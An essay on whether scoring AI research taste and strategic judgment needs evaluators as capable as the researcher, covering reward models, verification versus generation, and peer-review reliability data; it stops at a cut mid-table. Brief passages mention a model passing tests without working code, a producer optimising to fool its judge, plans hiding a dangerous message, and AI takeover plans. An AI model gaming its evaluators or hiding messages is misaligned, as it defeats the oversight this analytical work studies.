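# Do research taste and strategic judgment need evaluators as capable as the researcher?

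## What does the argument say?

Research taste is the ability to choose problems worth solving, choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Strategic judgment is the ability to choose a course of action that will work over a long period, under uncertainty and against other actors. AI developers want to train both abilities into their models, which already do much of the work that follows these choices. Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2025) that the company's model, Claude, came to write almost all of his team's research code during 2025. He said research taste might be a bottleneck for the rest of the work, because his team did not know how to evaluate it reliably.

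The main method for improving a model's choices needs scores. According to one argument, scoring research taste and strategic judgment takes an evaluator about as capable as the researcher or strategist. That leaves people, or models standing in for people, to do the scoring, and a system that learns from their preferences will also learn the faults in those preferences. If the argument is right, there are limits to how far AI systems can take over science and planning, and to how much anyone should trust them when they do.

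People use "research taste" in slightly different ways. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah (2021) defined it as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on, which is the narrow core of the definition above. For example, in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to read groups of project proposals, each group answering the same motivating question, and score every proposal from 1 to 5. Nobody had run any of the experiments. A researcher who decides which of two such proposals deserves the next few months of work is exercising taste, and a bad choice wastes that time.

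An example of strategic judgment is a company deciding whether to sell at a loss for a while to keep a new rival out of its market. The right choice depends on how long the rival's money will last and how the rival responds. The company might see the result in two years, but only for the option it chose.

### How training uses a score

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and a scorer gives each attempt a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The scores are the algorithm's only information about quality, so if a brilliant proposal and a merely plausible one get the same score, training does not favor the brilliant one.

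Some tasks suit this cycle much better than others. Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He listed five properties that help: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Choosing between two research proposals fits these properties poorly. Experts can answer quickly but may disagree. Running both projects gives a better answer but takes months.

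A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check. For example, a unit test runs code and compares the output with the expected one, and a proof checker goes through a formal proof line by line. Such checks can be flawed (a model may find a way to pass the test without writing working code), but they at least test a property of the work itself.

A reward model works differently. People compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. Developers then fit a model that gives each output $A$ a number $r(A)$, usually so that the predicted chance of people preferring $A$ to $B$ is

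$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

If the two numbers are equal, the reward model $r$ predicts an even split, and if $A$'s number is higher by 2, it predicts that about 88% of comparisons go to $A$. During training, $r$ replaces the people, who could never read every attempt. Sometimes another AI model makes the comparisons, following written instructions, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The reward model predicts a reaction to the work, so if people reliably prefer confident prose, it is working as designed when it gives confident prose a higher number.

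Mathematics shows how much a verifiable reward can leave out. On 4 January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof of a tightened version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, a second AI tool fixed some minor errors and translated the proof into Lean, a formal language that lets a computer verify each step. This established that the proof was correct but not how much the result mattered, since Lean would also accept a proof of a trivial fact, such as that 1,234,567 is not a multiple of 11. The mathematician Terence Tao judged the result's significance himself, and found the speed of drafting and revising more interesting than the solution. In a talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao made the wider point that an AI proof can pass Lean and still miss goals that mathematicians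 never had to write down. For instance, human authors normally cite the work they build on and record where they got stuck, so that others learn from the attempt.

### The four premises

With those two kinds of reward in hand, the argument goes as follows.

1. Novelty, importance and strategic soundness have no cheap, exact check at training time.
2. Recognising good work of this kind takes about as much judgment as producing it.
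3. So the reward must come from people or models that have that judgment.
4. Training on their approval optimises for approval, faults included.

The words "at training time" matter in premise 1 because many of these choices do get an answer eventually. Wei's example is a novel diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, made the same observation about AI research, where an idea is hard to judge in isolation but benchmark results eventually show whether it worked. He added a harder case from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The decisive test of an alignment idea may be to deploy a very powerful system and see whether it turns on its makers, and nobody can safely run that test to learn from it. So a missing check may mean that the check is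 slow, that it is dangerous, or that it does not exist. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares grouping all hard-to-verify tasks together to splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens. Premise 1 also groups them together, so an answer to it for slow checks may not help with dangerous ones.

People dispute premise 2 most directly. Leike claimed in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is easier than generation even for academic research. Yet he also wrote on X in April 2026 that most alignment research "requires research taste when evaluating". The two statements are compatible, and the reason helps show which premise matters most.

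The conclusion that the reward will come from fallible preferences rests mostly on premise 1. Even if judging a proposal took a tenth of the skill that writing it takes, the score would still be somebody's judgment, and training would still push the system towards whatever that person approves of. If premise 1 were false, and some program could measure importance as exactly as Lean checks validity, premise 2 would hardly matter, because nobody has to be a good mathematician to run a proof checker.

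Premise 2 adds a claim about change over time. If judging is about as hard as producing, a judge who is good enough today falls behind as the system improves, and the gap between what wins approval and what is actually good can grow. Without premise 2, a weaker judge might keep up for a long while. The demand for an evaluator *as capable as the researcher* therefore depends on premise 2, although the worry about inherited faults does not.

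Premise 4 follows from how the algorithm uses a score and requires no bad intent from anyone, including the system. According to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), the worst version is that the surviving errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Two meanings of "human-like"

The conclusion can be summarized as "training needs a human-like evaluator." The phrase "human-like evaluator" can mean two things, and evidence that training needs one is not evidence that it needs the other.

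The argument uses "human-like evaluator" in two senses. In the first, the evaluator is *as capable as the producer*, meaning that it judges with about the skill needed to do the work. A sufficiently good AI model would qualify. Premise 2 uses this sense. In the second, the evaluator *applies human standards of what matters*. Premise 1 uses this sense where it concerns importance, on the view that importance can't be checked automatically because the standard lies in what people care about. The phrase "that judgment" in Premise 3 conflates the two senses, though an evaluator can easily meet one without the other. A layperson who badly wants a cure for a disease has the right standards but can't tell which of two immunology projects is more likely to find one. A brilliant system with strange interests would have the skill to judge the projects but lack the right standards.

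Chenhao Tan (2025) argued for the second sense in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*. In his view, science has no value in itself. Research requires allocating limited time, attention and money among endless possibilities, and which uses are important depends on personal goals, ethics and collective priorities. He concluded that people cannot delegate these choices to machines, partly because a machine cannot be held accountable for them.

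The first half of this seems stronger than the second. If importance depends on human priorities, then the standard has to come from people, but it doesn't follow that a person must apply it every time. A reward model is an attempt to learn such a standard and apply it at scale. Accountability is another reason to keep people in charge, but it has little to do with whether a system can learn to choose well. The point also doesn't cover everything in premise 1. Whether an idea is new and whether a plan will achieve a given goal are questions of fact, though the first is sometimes hard to answer and the choice of goal depends on values.

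Even importance may not be entirely a matter of values. Mathematicians disagree about this in their own field. Peter Woit's blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* previewed a symposium at which the Fields medallist Tim Gowers was to ask whether mathematical interest is just a matter of taste.

People may also misread their own standards, so an evaluator can share human standards perfectly and still misapply them. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, another LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical AI that gives a buyer a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for the buyer's long-term values. The buyer can't check the proof because they don't know whether its assumptions about those values are correct.

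### Which tasks the argument covers

Much of this debate now uses a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that Leike introduced in 2024. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. However, Bowkis and colleagues do not claim that all fuzzy tasks are a problem.

 

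A task is fuzzy if nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer right. People still judge some fuzzy tasks very well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, so Bowkis and colleagues defined a narrower class, hard-to-supervise tasks, as fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. They put steering a body of research in this class, and gave the example of the 19th-century physicists who accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without evidence for it.

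The word "systematic" matters for training. If judges disagree at random, much of the error will average out as a developer collects more judgments. But if they lean the same way, more data teaches the system their shared mistake more exactly. Premise 4 therefore describes a minor problem on some fuzzy tasks and a serious one on hard-to-supervise tasks. Determining which kind of task research taste is requires evidence about actual judges.

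Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts domains by how people evaluate work in them. In "number go up" domains, people mainly check whether a quantitative measure improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was interesting or a hypothesis fits the data. Carlsmith thinks they have a good record of answering these questions, thanks to experiments and formal methods like mathematics. In conceptual research, evaluators have neither available when they must judge the work, so they can only think and argue. He thinks the human record is much weaker in this kind of research, which includes philosophy and futurism, although philosophers agree reasonably well on which work is good even where they disagree about the answers.

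Carlsmith sorts research by how it is evaluated, regardless of how much insight it took. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it made predictions that people could test, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. He classes research taste in AI development as normal science, and developing overall alignment strategies as conceptual research. The line is blurrier for training, though. An experiment can test a hypothesis, but somebody has to choose the experiment first, and anyone evaluating that choice before the result is in can rely only on thinking and argument. Waiting for the result would help, but it would make scoring much slower.

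### Who makes the argument

Few writers defend all four premises together. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, come close for hard-to-supervise tasks. They hold that direct training on human feedback is not enough for such tasks, because approval does not show that the work is correct. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argued that strategic judgment, and the skill of turning vague concerns into precise questions, now limit alignment research more than technical execution does. He thought AI was unlikely, within 18 months, to replace the human judgment needed to evaluate such work. Baig and colleagues accept a version of premise 3 for measurement, saying that tests of the hardest-to-verify tasks have to treat human judgment as the ground truth.

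Others accept much of the argument but expect to find ways around the problem. Carlsmith agrees that poor evaluation is a barrier, both to reinforcement learning and to improving a system by trial and error, because developers need to tell good output from bad. He proposes automating the experimental parts of alignment research first, then using that automated labour to build better ways of evaluating the conceptual parts. He also aims only for work at the level of the best human experts, so that the system is not too far ahead of its evaluators. Leike conceded that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. He suggested training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many things that a researcher with better taste would skip and then filtering the findings.

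*Reinforcement learning agency and taste* raises a more basic objection, denying that the lack of verifiable rewards is the bottleneck. People acquire scientific judgment from noisy, partial feedback, so learning it cannot require an exact check. The paper gives more weight to how much control a learner has over its own exploration before the feedback arrives.

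## Is judging work easier than producing it?

According to premise 2, recognising good research or a good strategy takes about as much judgment as producing it. Everyday experience seems to contradict this. Most people can tell that a meal is good without being able to cook it, and a referee may need only an afternoon to review a paper that took a year to write. AI researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. The idea comes partly from computer science, which has an exact theory of one kind of checking.

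### Why a finished Sudoku is easy to check

Wei used Sudoku as an example of a task that is slow to solve and trivial to check. The solver starts with a nine-by-nine grid that has some digits in place, and fills in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. To check a finished grid, a person goes through the 27 rows, columns and boxes and makes sure that the original digits are unchanged. If a puzzle starts with 30 digits, the 51 empty cells allow 9<sup>51</sup> possible fillings, a number with 49 digits. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these by reasoning, but the work can still grow very quickly as the grid gets larger.

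Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems take, sorts yes-or-no questions into classes. The class P contains the questions a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check within the same kind of limit. "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is in NP because a finished grid can serve as the certificate. For a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, the checker looks at each of the *n*<sup>2</sup> cells three times, so doubling the side of the grid quadruples the work.

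The certificate makes checking easy because the checker can skip the search that the solver needed to find it. Each remaining step is a small test that takes no insight, so a child who has never solved a Sudoku can check a completed one. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast method of solution, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP.

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes the result. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but anyone given the primes can multiply them and confirm the answer in a split second.

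### Claims that have no certificate

The answer may be harder to check if the question is whether a Sudoku has *no* solution. A finished grid proves that the answer is "no", but a "yes" means that every possible filling fails, and there is no obvious short proof of that. Such questions, where a "no" has a short proof and a "yes" may not, belong to a class called co-NP.

The claim "This plan has no fatal flaw" has the same form. Suppose a proposal would test a tutoring programme by comparing the grades of pupils who signed up with those of pupils who did not. A critic can point out that keener pupils are more likely to sign up, and anyone can follow the objection once they hear it. That one sentence is enough to show that the plan has a flaw, but no similar sentence could show that a plan has none, because a reader would have to consider every way it might go wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong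 post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gave the example of a plan that might contain a dangerous hidden message. Even if the plan contains no such message, that is not easy to confirm by looking at it.

For a similar reason, it is hard to certify that a research problem is the best one available. Naming a better problem would refute the claim, but establishing it would require comparing the problem with every alternative, including those nobody has thought of yet. Mathematicians can sometimes avoid checking every alternative, as when they prove that a circle encloses more area than any other shape with the same perimeter. But that proof relies on area being exactly defined, and nobody has an exact definition of how much a research problem matters.

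Strategic judgment also has to account for opponents. The same commenter suggested that checking whether some actions are the first half of a plan to take over the world is closer to the problems in a class called PSPACE, which includes many two-player games. A company that sells at a loss to keep out a rival has a sound strategy if it has a good answer to each of the rival's possible responses, then to each response after that. If the rival has ten options in every round, a complete justification over six rounds has to cover a million sequences, even though the plan itself might fit on one page.

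These comparisons are limited, because a question needs an exact definition before it can belong to any of these classes. A reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the post with the fridge buyer, illustrates this with the problem of counting how many combinations of true and false values satisfy a logical formula. Checking an answer seems very hard, but anyone can write a slow program that tries every combination. Nobody can write even a slow program to find which fridge is best for a buyer's long-term values. Choosing a research problem is like choosing the fridge in this respect, so although P and NP help explain what makes checking easy, they can't show how hard it is to judge importance.

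### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, the AI alignment researcher who wrote both of those posts, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people take too broad a lesson from P and NP. By definition, NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. So P ≠ NP supports only the claim that verification is easier than generation *where verification is easy*, which he called "rather a less impressive claim."

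He gave a counterexample. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since one that prints a single word and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. A commenter offered a more practical example that uses the same multiplication as Cook's. Multiplying two primes is an easy way to produce a number with exactly two prime factors, but it is very hard to confirm that a large number has this property if one receives only the number.

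Wentworth gave everyday examples in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, listing things he had bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle, a desk and a refrigerator. He claimed that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it was bad in ways he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers overlook these flaws, so the flaws don't affect sales and manufacturers have little reason to remove them. In a reply, he described getting a sore neck at a desk. People adjust their posture to an awkward screen without thinking about it, and the pain comes hours later, so it takes some investigation to connect the two.

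Wentworth's example of outsourced code is closer to research. A contractor delivers a large piece of software, and the customer wants to know whether it does what they wanted and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools can in principle check both, but only if the customer first describes the desired behaviour in a formal language. Wentworth said that writing that description takes at least as much work as writing the code.

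Two more of his examples concern missing information. A reader of a biology paper can look for signs of manipulated statistics or clumsily invented data, but often can't tell from the paper alone whether its main result is right. If 100 workers each build one part of an expensive, one-off product and it fails, a worker may not be able to find out whether their own part was to blame, which would make even the final outcome a poor measure of any one person's work.

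Wentworth concluded that the delegator's own incompetence is a major obstacle to delegating alignment research to AI. People would receive work that is bad in ways they don't know to look for, as he does when he buys a chair.

This shows that judging can be hard, which is a different claim from premise 2. One respondent to the post objected that "verification is easier than generation" is a comparison, so unnoticed flaws in a refrigerator count against it only if making a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. That seems right, since someone who misses half of a refrigerator's defects is still far better at judging refrigerators than at building them. Wentworth answered that, for the safety of an AI system, a single property that is both vital and hard to verify is enough to block delegation. This is a good reason not to trust a weak judge with the final approval of a dangerous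 system, but a weaker reason to think that such a judge can't help train a better researcher, since a training score can be useful without catching everything.

### Asking for work that the judge can check

A judge can reject work that is hard to check and ask for work that is easier to check. One reply to Wentworth's halting example compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile that is barely over six inches may take special equipment and a debate about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does.

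The producer can also supply evidence. Another commenter said that Wentworth's example went wrong because, in complexity theory, verifying means checking a proof that comes with the solution. In the two-primes example, the judge's difficulty disappears if the producer supplies the primes along with their product. How hard work is to judge therefore depends partly on what evidence the judge may demand. For a research proposal, this could be a prediction whose failure would count against the idea, a comparison with the nearest earlier work, or a small preliminary experiment.

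A judge who accepts only what they can follow will reject some good ideas because the argument for them is long or unfamiliar. If good taste sometimes means seeing promise where others don't, the rejected ideas may include the most valuable ones.

Judges can accept a smaller share of bad work by sending back whatever they doubt. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 proposals are good, and that a judge accepts 50 of the good ones and 45 of the 900 bad ones. About 53% of accepted proposals are then good, compared with 10% of all proposals. If the judge instead rejects every proposal that leaves them in doubt, and accepts only 20 good ones and 2 bad ones, about 91% of accepted proposals are good. The judge then has to read about 45 proposals for each one they accept, up from about 11, but an AI system can easily write more.

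The mistakes that lower quality are the ones a judge makes confidently, since doubts the judge is aware of mostly just slow the work down. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* drew the same distinction for code review, where a good reviewer who can't follow something asks for an explanation or a simpler version. The commenter thought good reviewers rarely make confident mistakes, but accepted that bugs still slip through.

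Work that fools the judge may not stay rare if the producer is looking for it. An opposing comment under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* warned that a producer who optimises against the judge will search for such work, including work that raises no doubts to begin with. The comment added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. The defender of verification replied that almost nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work to an AI system requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

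The two sides also disagreed about software security. The defender conceded that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one hole and the reviewer has to look everywhere. But once someone else finds and explains the hole, confirming the explanation is fairly easy, so an AI system that finds flaws could make a human judge much stronger. The defender had looked at entries from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once somebody pointed it out.

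The other side doubted that such examples prove much, because people would mostly fail to notice the cases where verification is hopeless. The defender replied that researchers can look for problems that take one hour, ten hours or 100 hours to recognise, and can use fields where the truth eventually comes out. For example, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking into the system. A third commenter raised what may be the better objection, that fixing flaws until an AI system reports no more does not show that none remain. Confirming that the list of flaws is complete is harder than confirming each one, just as proving that a Sudoku puzzle has no solution is harder than checking a completed grid.

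### Christiano's case from research

Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher named in the title of Wentworth's post, holds that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. In theoretical computer science, the field he knows best, he says a mediocre person can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. In physics, confirming that general relativity explains the known observations is far easier than inventing the theory, and testing a quantum computer is easier than building one. He thinks the same is true of philosophy, futurism and alignment research, particularly if the work has to come with a convincing justification, though he admits the evidence there is less objective.

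His claim about machine learning is conditional on the judge having more data than a paper usually contains. To recognise a good paper, the judge may need to inspect the code or wait for an independent replication. This fits the examples above, in which the ease of judging depended largely on the evidence available to the judge.

Critics answer that in many fields most of the skill is knowing what to ask. A non-programmer can see that a program runs, but may not think to ask whether anyone else will be able to modify it. Experts can miss things too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Although mathematicians had the complete written argument and their field has unusually clear standards, they generally accepted the proof for eleven years before one of them found the error.

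Christiano's examples support the claim that judging work is easier than producing it, but mostly for finished work. Physicists assessing general relativity today can compare it with more than a century of observations, while someone deciding in advance whether a line of work deserves several years has neither the theory nor the observations. Similarly, a programmer can usually review a colleague's finished feature faster than they could have written it. But judging whether it was the right feature to build requires understanding the plan for the whole product, and judging whether the product was a good idea requires understanding the market. At each step up, judging requires more of the knowledge that went into making the choice. The difference in difficulty between judging and producing probably narrows in the same way as one moves from checking an experiment to choosing a research agenda.

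Even so, Christiano's mediocre computer scientist is a reasonable counterexample to premise 2. They know the field well enough to see why an idea is new and what it would make possible, but they are clearly less capable than the person who had the idea.

### What a verifier adds to a weak generator

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* shows mathematically how valuable a good judge can be. It analyses a language model that has to write a text satisfying some constraint, with help from a process verifier that determines whether the beginning of a text can still be continued in a way that satisfies the constraint. Even in very simple settings, access to the verifier can make an intractable task tractable.

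If a combination lock has 20 digits and opens only when all of them are right, a person guessing blindly may need up to 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, the person needs at most ten attempts per digit, or 200 in total. The person is no better at guessing, but the clicks let them discard a wrong beginning before trying the many endings that could follow it. One simple algorithm in the paper works similarly. It proposes the next small piece of text, checks it with the verifier, and tries again after a rejection. In the paper's tests, a version that can also erase the last few pieces improved accuracy, efficiency and diversity over standard methods.

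For research, this would mean that a modest producer could do excellent work with the right judge. But the theorem assumes a verifier and doesn't show that one is easy to build. For a large Sudoku, determining whether a half-filled grid can still lead to a solution is about as hard as solving the puzzle. The equivalent in research would be judging, six months into a project, whether it can still succeed. That ability is a large part of research taste, and the theorem assumes it, so the theorem can't establish that judging research is easier than doing it.

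### How much a weak judge is worth

Checking finished attempts takes less skill than producing them. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) proposed having a language model write a fixed number of solutions to a school mathematics problem, then submitting the one ranked highest by a second model trained for that purpose. One reason the paper gave for this design was that verification is generally simpler than generation. The ranking model can misjudge some solutions and still help, as long as the ones it ranks highest are better on average than a random pick.

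A small calculation shows how much better. Suppose a system writes *n* research proposals. Each has a true quality *Q*, and a judge gives it a score *S*. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that together they follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with correlation *r*. A perfect judge has *r* = 1, and a judge who scores at random has *r* = 0. One can then write

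$$Q = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where *Z* is the part of a proposal's quality that the judge's score carries no information about. If the judge picks the proposal with the highest score, this raises *S* but leaves the average of *Z* at zero. So the expected quality of the chosen proposal is

$$E[Q_{\text{chosen}}] = r \times m_n,$$

where *m<sub>n</sub>* is the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The formula has no term for whether the judge could have written any of the proposals.

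Experiments more often report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a judge picks the better item. Under the same assumptions,

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}.$$

A judge only slightly more accurate than chance can still help in choosing among research proposals. Accuracies measured in tests of AI models as judges of research include about 60% and about 77%, where guessing would get 50%. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between the judge's ratings and actual quality. If such a judge picks the one it rates highest of 16 proposals, the expected quality is 0.31 × 1.77, or about 0.55, standard deviations above average, which is about the 71st percentile. An accuracy of 77% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75 and raises expected quality by about 1.3 standard deviations, to around the 91st percentile.

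The 60% judge choosing among 16 proposals does about as well as a perfect judge choosing between two. Adding proposals helps, but slowly. To match a perfect judge with 16 proposals, the 77% judge would need about 65, and the 60% judge about 100 million. A better judge therefore helps a great deal, although even a poor one is useful.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has shown that the quality of research proposals follows a normal distribution, and a few ideas may be worth more than all the others combined. The figure of 100 million depends entirely on the far tail of that distribution, where the assumption of normality is least reliable. A judge's accuracy on one collection of papers may also not carry over to another, especially if its proposals are closer in quality.

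The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are random, so averaging reduces them. If twelve judges are each 60% accurate and make independent errors, their average score is about 77% accurate. But if half of the variance in their errors comes from a mistake they all share, such as a preference for fashionable topics, averaging even an unlimited number of these judges would give only about 64% accuracy.

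A judge much weaker than the producer can therefore still provide a useful training signal if its errors are random, and premise 2 matters mainly when they are systematic. This also applies to the premise's claim about change over time. Suppose training removes the obviously bad proposals and halves the spread of quality among the rest, while the judge's errors stay the same size. The accuracy of the 77% judge falls to about 66%, and the gain from picking the best of 16 falls from about 1.3 of the original standard deviations to about 0.4. If the errors are random, averaging four independent judgments of each proposal brings accuracy back to 77%. The developer can then still tell which proposals are better, but needs four times as many judgments.

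## How reliable are human experts at judging research?

A developer who wants to use experts' judgments as a reward signal needs to know how often experts disagree and whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction, because averaging their judgments removes only independent errors. Disagreement is much easier to measure, since a conference can have two groups of reviewers judge the same paper.

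### Two committees, one paper

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has done this twice. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. Each committee had at least three reviewers for the paper and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews and helps make the decision.

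Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rates, they would have disagreed on about 39%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if papers were accepted at random. As before, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A paper that one committee rejected had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. The committees agreed much less about the best work. They picked 29 and 25 papers to highlight with a talk, and only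 three papers were on both lists.

Afterwards, the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. In 48% of responses, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. Another 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and 7% thought the other committee was right. Some of the differences had a clearer cause, such as an incorrect proof that only one committee noticed. People who know the work well also disagree. When the organisers asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, the co-authors disagreed about which of two was better around a third of the time.

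The noise seems to be persistent. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public review scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree about a paper at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The estimate was 20–25% from 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. The method underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

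### How much averaging helps

The experiments also allow a rough estimate of how good one reviewer is. If two reviewers' scores correlate at $\rho$ and their errors are independent, the average scores of two groups of $k$ reviewers correlate at

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

In 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before any discussion. According to Huang's count, a paper usually had four reviewers, which makes $\rho$, the correlation between two individual reviewers' scores, about 0.25. If a paper's "quality" is the average score it would get from an unlimited number of reviewers, and scores follow a normal distribution, then one reviewer would pick the better of two random papers about 67% of the time, four reviewers 77%, and sixteen reviewers 87%. Averaging improves accuracy, but each of these 10-point gains takes four times as many reviewers.

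It works less well if the reviewers influence each other. Cortes and Lawrence modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j},$$

where $f_i$ is what all the paper's reviewers see in it, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. So once they had corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion.

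If those opinions were independent, the averages of two groups of three reviewers should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55. Part of the gap may come from discussion, since reviewers on a committee read each other's comments and can revise their scores. In the model, their agreement then counts as a property of the paper, a problem Huang also noted in his own estimates. In 2021, author replies and reviewer discussion raised the correlation between committees only from 0.575 to 0.586. A developer who wants independent judgments should probably collect them before the judges talk.

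All of this measures agreement, and people can agree on something false. Cortes and Lawrence pointed out that two committees that both accepted papers based on their number of references would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be useless. They argued that if errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may even be preferable, because consistent ones could shut out the same kind of paper every time.

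### Did high scores go to influential papers?

To test whether the reviewers had been right, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

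That conclusion may be a little harsh. Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations are also a flawed measure of a paper's value, and the scores were meant to reflect rigour and clarity as well as importance. Reviewers did slightly better when they answered a separate yes-or-no question about whether the work might have a major impact. Their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Their confidence in their own reviews was more strongly correlated with citations, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

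Still, the result fits the lack of agreement about which papers deserved a talk. It also suggests that reviewers would help less once training had removed the bad proposals.

### Judging an idea before anyone tries it

Unlike conference reviewers, a person exercising research taste usually has to judge without seeing results. Two studies measured how much difference the results make.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers who work on language software to each propose a new way of prompting a language model. An AI system wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then put all the ideas into the same style, and 79 expert reviewers rated them from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them. The AI ideas scored higher for novelty, 5.64 against 4.84, and about the same overall. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how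 exciting they found an idea (0.85) and barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study did not agree much. The study split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half put those ideas on the same side. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same measure gives 66.0% for the NeurIPS 2021 experiment and 71.9% for a set of ICLR 2024 papers. Agreement was also low at first among the AI safety researchers who rated proposals for *TASTE*.

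In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them. They spent 103 hours on average, changed only details of the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

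| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
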